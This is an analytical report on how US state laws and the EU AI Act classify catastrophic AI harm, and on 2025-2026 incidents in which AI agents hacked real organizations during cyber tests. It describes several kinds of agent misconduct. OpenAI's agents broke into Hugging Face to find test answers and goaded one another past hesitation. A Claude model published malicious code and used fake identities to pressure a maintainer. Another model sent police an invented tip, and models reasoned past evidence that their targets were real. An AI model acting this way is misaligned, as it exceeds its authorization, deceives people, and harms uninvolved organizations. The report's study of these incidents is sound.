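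The words "other than a foundation model" address a version of the problem of the two fires. If two companies' models would each have given the terrorist the same help, each company could say that its own model made no difference because the other was available. The exclusion rules out that excuse because it compares the model with books, websites and human experts. The comparison could be difficult in practice because people post text from AI models on ordinary websites. If a guide on a website came from a chatbot, it is unclear whether the website counts as a source other than a foundation model.

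The exclusion would protect the company much less in the invented event, even if everything the system knew about pathogens was in textbooks. The exclusion covers only the information in a model's output, while the risk under the crime clause comes from the system's conduct, such as hiring contractors.

### The clause that New York removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two versions define harm quite differently.

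The first, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a model. The harm had to come about through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whoever created or used it, or through an AI model's conduct. That conduct had to occur without meaningful human intervention and be of a kind that would, if a human committed it, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

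Both parts were broader than California's. The first covers the invented event without raising the question of whom the system was assisting, and it would also cover a pathogen made in an automated laboratory. The second might cover the careless system at the chemical plant.

Under the same version, harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described this as a narrower standard than California's.

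The rule resembles Hart and Honoré's principle about intervening acts, except that it did not require the later person to act freely or know the facts. A company could therefore have argued that it applied to the deceived contractors who released the pathogen. If that argument had succeeded, the law might not have covered the hypothetical event, since mass killing by unwitting contractors is hardly a probable consequence of releasing a model, but it would still have covered the same killing by robots.

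"Probable consequence" was also ambiguous for misuse, because the probability could be judged for one user or for all users together. Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in 10 million wants its help to kill on a large scale. Any particular user is extremely unlikely to want this, but about ten users would, and if users are independent, the chance that at least one does is over 99.99 percent. A developer would naturally focus on the individual user, and the attorney general on all users.

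The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that rule. It uses the term "catastrophic risk" and has the same three clauses as California's law, joined by "or". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the new definition relies on the same general categories of conduct as the old one. That is true of the weapons and crime clauses, but the earlier text did not treat evasion of control as a separate kind of critical harm.

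Like the earlier version, New York's amending bill does not prevent a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm (New York State Senate, 2026). This probably gives a developer little protection against the state's own penalties, because those are for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following a framework. For example, a company that failed to report a pathogen attack within the state's 72-hour limit could not excuse the delay by arguing that a terrorist was responsible for the attack.

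The definition of harm also had greater legal consequences in the first version, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law contains no such prohibition, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. A company has more reason to want other people's crimes left out of a definition that can stop it from releasing a product than out of one that mainly determines what it must write down and report.

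### An earlier bill and a later copy

California had gone through a similar change. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 is meant to implement their report. An analysis for the California Legislature calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch.

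SB 1047 separately listed harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and autonomous conduct by an AI system that would be a serious crime if a human committed it, followed by other grave harms of comparable severity. That last category could have covered a terrorist who used an AI system's help to plan a conventional bombing, provided the attack was severe enough. It would have made the choice of weapon less important, but made it harder for developers to know in advance what the law covered.

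Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The definition in the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same three clauses and exclusions as the California and New York definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to those two. The invented event would therefore get the same answers in all three states.

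The main difference is that large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An auditor might notice that a company's weapons team and misalignment team had each left the invented event to the other. But the audit checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, and the company chooses the thresholds in that framework. If the framework covered dangerous knowledge and dangerous goals only separately, an auditor could find that the company had followed it fully.

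### The European list

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks are specific to the models' most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on, for example, public health and safety. Recital 110, in the explanatory text before the act's articles, gives examples. One item covers intentional misuse together with unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and the next covers CBRN risks, such as lower barriers to developing weapons. The invented event belongs under both, since the first item describes how the harm starts and the second describes the weapon.

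A recital helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detailed guidance. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can rely on the code's safety chapter to meet their duties on systemic risk, according to the European Commission (2025). As in the American states, the duties apply to developers. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the first commitment, as published by the Future of Life Institute, these providers undertake to keep the systemic risks "stemming from their models" acceptable.

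According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the four risks that providers must always assess are CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code lists general types of risk and, separately, these four, which need particular attention. A pathogen attack by a misaligned AI system could therefore count as a CBRN risk, a loss of control and a risk to public health.

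An event can fall under both the code's CBRN entry and its loss of control entry. The CBRN entry covers risks from enabling attacks or accidents, including but not limited to helping malicious actors. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and misalignment is one possible cause. The invented event fits this wording better than California's control clause, because people who don't know what a system is doing are not reliably directing it. Under either text, someone could still object that the company could have shut the system down.

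The code also gives providers a reason to consider the two entries together. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that providers must consider several sources of risk, including a model's capabilities and its propensities (how it tends to behave). A source here is anything that adds to the risk, not only the agent that starts the harm. A provider that assessed loss of control without considering what the model knew about pathogens would omit one of these sources.

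A pathogen attack by a misaligned model can safely be counted under both CBRN and loss of control as long as nobody adds the two totals together. Counting it under only one can affect whether a model passes, because providers have to set an acceptable level of risk in advance and reduce each risk below it. They usually set these levels by capability, but this example uses invented probabilities for simplicity. Suppose a provider accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 under each entry. The probability is 0.6 in 1,000 for terrorist attacks with a CBRN weapon, 0.6 for pathogen attacks by the misaligned model, and 0.3 for every other loss of control, and no two of these can happen together. If the provider counts the model's pathogen attacks only as loss of control, the totals are 0.6 for CBRN and 0.9 for loss of control, and the model passes. If it counts them under both, the CBRN total is 1.2,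 and the provider has to reduce that risk before it can release the model.

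## Cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026: attacks by people using AI and by AI agents

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has built a weapon of mass destruction on its own initiative, so nobody has had to apply these laws to such a case. The closest real events are hacks. In one, spies directed an AI system, but in several others, AI systems broke into organizations that nobody had told them to attack.

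### Spies who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign using its AI model, Claude. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarizes the company's findings. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, tried to infiltrate about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently. Anthropic said the group succeeded in a few cases.

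Anthropic published its full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, in November 2025. Despite the word "AI-orchestrated", the company treated the campaign as misuse by malicious actors, and the team that investigates misuse handled it. Claude's large share of the work didn't change this classification, because people had planned the campaign and wanted the information. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists the report under the group's label. Its entry for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse has 37 such labels.

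Anthropic also aimed its response mainly at people. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations, shared its findings with government agencies and added tools for detecting misuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Banning accounts could not have stopped the attacks of 2026, which began in tests that developers or their partners were running.

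The group also hid its purpose from Claude. In the invented event, an AI system hides its purpose from human contractors, so Claude was in the same position as the contractors.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company did not yet know whose agents they were, though it referred to an "attacker". It reported the incident to law enforcement and apologized to users for any disruption. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations.

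Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own agents, rather than an outside criminal, were behind the intrusion that Hugging Face had reported to the police. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, and the models had gone into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the damage in more detail, reporting that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI now called the agents' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The phrase is fair because other companies' models may soon be as capable, but it also presents OpenAI's failure as partly everyone's problem.

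Other accounts of the Hugging Face breach emphasized different causes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) called it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack and stated that no human had directed it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasized the human response in its title, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also focused on what the company had missed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI itself had concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

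For people who defend networks, it may matter little whether an attack comes from a person or an AI model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the familiar lessons apply in both cases and that only the operator's speed and autonomy are new. A hospital planner could similarly argue that the source of a pathogen matters little when preparing for an outbreak.

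The programmer Willison (2026) used yet another name in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. "Accidental" describes OpenAI's part well, because nobody there wanted to attack Hugging Face. It is less accurate about the agents, which broke in deliberately, though apparently without wanting to do damage. One of them reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others saw what was happening and declined to join. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

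In response, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs, tightened its security and expanded alignment training. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the agents' behavior. According to Fortune, it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier weeks when staff had missed warnings.

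### Anthropic changes its description

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations.

In the first case, a model took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In the second, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a model compromised a company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. These details come from Anthropic. Two of the organizations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

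In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left them connected. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

Press reports put more emphasis on what the models did. The word "hacked" in the title of Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, is accurate. Fortune wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, which fits OpenAI's case better because Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open.

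The OECD incident database entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) both labels the breaches an "AI Incident" and describes them as a malfunction due to misconfigured tests. But an AI system generated that classification, and the OECD warns that the database does not represent its official views.

In a letter to Congress quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". By 31 August, the company had changed its position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

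On 9 September Anthropic named the two problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's later account is more credible because it goes against the company's interest in blaming a faulty connection, which is easier to fix than a faulty model.

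The two explanations led to different changes. For the operational failure, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and asked testers to verify that their systems were isolated, state which targets were allowed, and monitor the models in real time. For the alignment failure, it added tests for the behavior. It also agreed to give METR access to the records and its employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

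### Questions from Congress and regulators

On 10 August, 29 members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Those who wrote to OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "deeply troubling cybersecurity incident" (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). Those who wrote to Anthropic asked about "potential negligence" (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). Casar's office (2026) also released a letter asking the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies.

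Companies can be held responsible for negligence, so legislators have reason to ask about it whatever they think of the model. But Casar, a Texas Democrat, was also concerned about the model's role. In his reply to Anthropic, Casar (2026) objected that the company had not released its logs, and he was troubled by a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion". His office's press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), nevertheless called the incidents security lapses and quoted his concern about the "limited scope" of the investigation at OpenAI.

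In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Later that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, the commission's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

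### Whether a misconfigured test makes it a human failure

There is a good case for blaming people. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, which would make the misconfiguration a but-for cause. Anthropic also told Claude to break into something but did not list which systems were off limits, and it ran the models without the safeguards it gives its public products.

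People at OpenAI made serious mistakes too. In late May, a team there saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests, and it later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that running a model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. An explanation of the breach that leaves out human choices with such large effects is incomplete.

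But the model's choices also pass the but-for test. Suppose a company hires a locksmith to break into a mock-up of an office but mistakenly sends him to a real one. The company is at fault if he reasonably believes that everything inside is a prop. But if he finds a family's photographs and unopened letters, decides that they must be props too, and empties the safe, the company's mistake doesn't fully explain what he did.

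Anthropic's experiments suggest that the models were like this locksmith to different degrees. Researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the database, had recognized that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might well have prevented that breach.

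Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, was harder to stop. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behavior, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This is better evidence of biased reasoning than the model's own statements. When Anthropic tried to examine the model's internal workings, it found only weak evidence that the model did not believe what it said.

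The third model stopped on its own during the misconfigured test, but it continued the attack in most replays, so it may have stopped only by chance.

A separate incident is more informative because the models had internet access by design rather than by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave them that access for cyber tests in July. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 that used Mythos 5.

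In one case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The conditions were similar, so most of the difference must come from the models. AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

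One could still blame the people who connected a model to the internet with its safeguards off, which AISI no longer does as standard practice. But their mistake would then be misjudging what the model would do, and the model's behavior made that judgment wrong.

Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 found a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which was classified as spam. Its instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. A developer could add forms to the list, but better instructions can't prevent every problem because nobody can list every foolish thing a model might do.

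The claim that a misconfigured test makes the event a human failure and not an AI one is therefore wrong. It is strongest for Opus 4.7 and weakest for Hugging Face, where OpenAI had not given the agents internet access and they obtained it themselves. A company that accepted the claim might fix the connection and release the same model, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not detect misalignment this severe.

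Whether to call the models "misaligned" depends on how one describes their goals. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its incidents, so its models pursued an intended goal recklessly. OpenAI's agents are closer to the definition used here, because many tried to get a passing score by cheating and some abandoned their own tasks to gather credentials and access for the group. In both companies' incidents, the agents chose real targets that no person had selected, so the agents were the source of those attacks even though people had set the task.

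### Whether software attacks are evidence about lethal weapons

The attacks provide some evidence of how AI agents respond when people or circumstances block them. After the third Claude model failed to reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up either. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An AI system with a lethal goal and such persistence might switch weapons, much as terrorists switched from hijackings to kidnappings.

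One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". If one agent can get another to hack despite its hesitation, developers should not assume that an agent that first refuses to help with something worse will keep refusing.

An experiment at Anthropic connects hacking with weapons more directly. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, it attacked other organizations' systems and was willing to give advice on making bioweapons if this would satisfy whoever was grading it. Its habit of doing whatever earns a high score had carried over from one kind of harm to another. But the researchers had trained the model to behave badly, and giving advice in a simulation is very different from making a weapon. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to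 the same degree in the cyber simulations.

There are good reasons to doubt that the comparison goes much further. The agents had been told to hack in the tests, so they only had to hack the wrong target. Nobody had asked them to hurt anyone, and an agent that will break into a database to finish a test might still refuse to kill. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The refusals by some of OpenAI's agents suggest that an agent can respect limits even when others in its group ignore them, though nobody knows how reliably agents would do so if lives were at stake.

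Hacking computers is also very different from building a weapon. An agent can try thousands of computers in a day and can usually try again if it fails, whereas each failed attempt to obtain materials for a weapon may alert somebody. An agent's ability to switch from one computer to another is therefore poor evidence that an AI system could switch from computers to pathogens. The damage to Hugging Face also does not help to estimate how many people a biological attack would kill.

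If Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the spies' campaign, a small group could attempt operations that once needed many skilled hackers. This supports the argument that AI makes large harmful projects possible without many willing helpers. But the campaign has a similar limitation as evidence, because all of Claude's work was on computers, not in a laboratory.

The more relevant skill for the invented event is getting people to do physical work without learning its purpose. The closest parallel is Mythos 5's use of fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve some code. Mythos 5 was willing to deceive a stranger to get what it needed, but the deception failed. Persuading contractors to make and release a pathogen would take a much longer deception than seeking approval for code.
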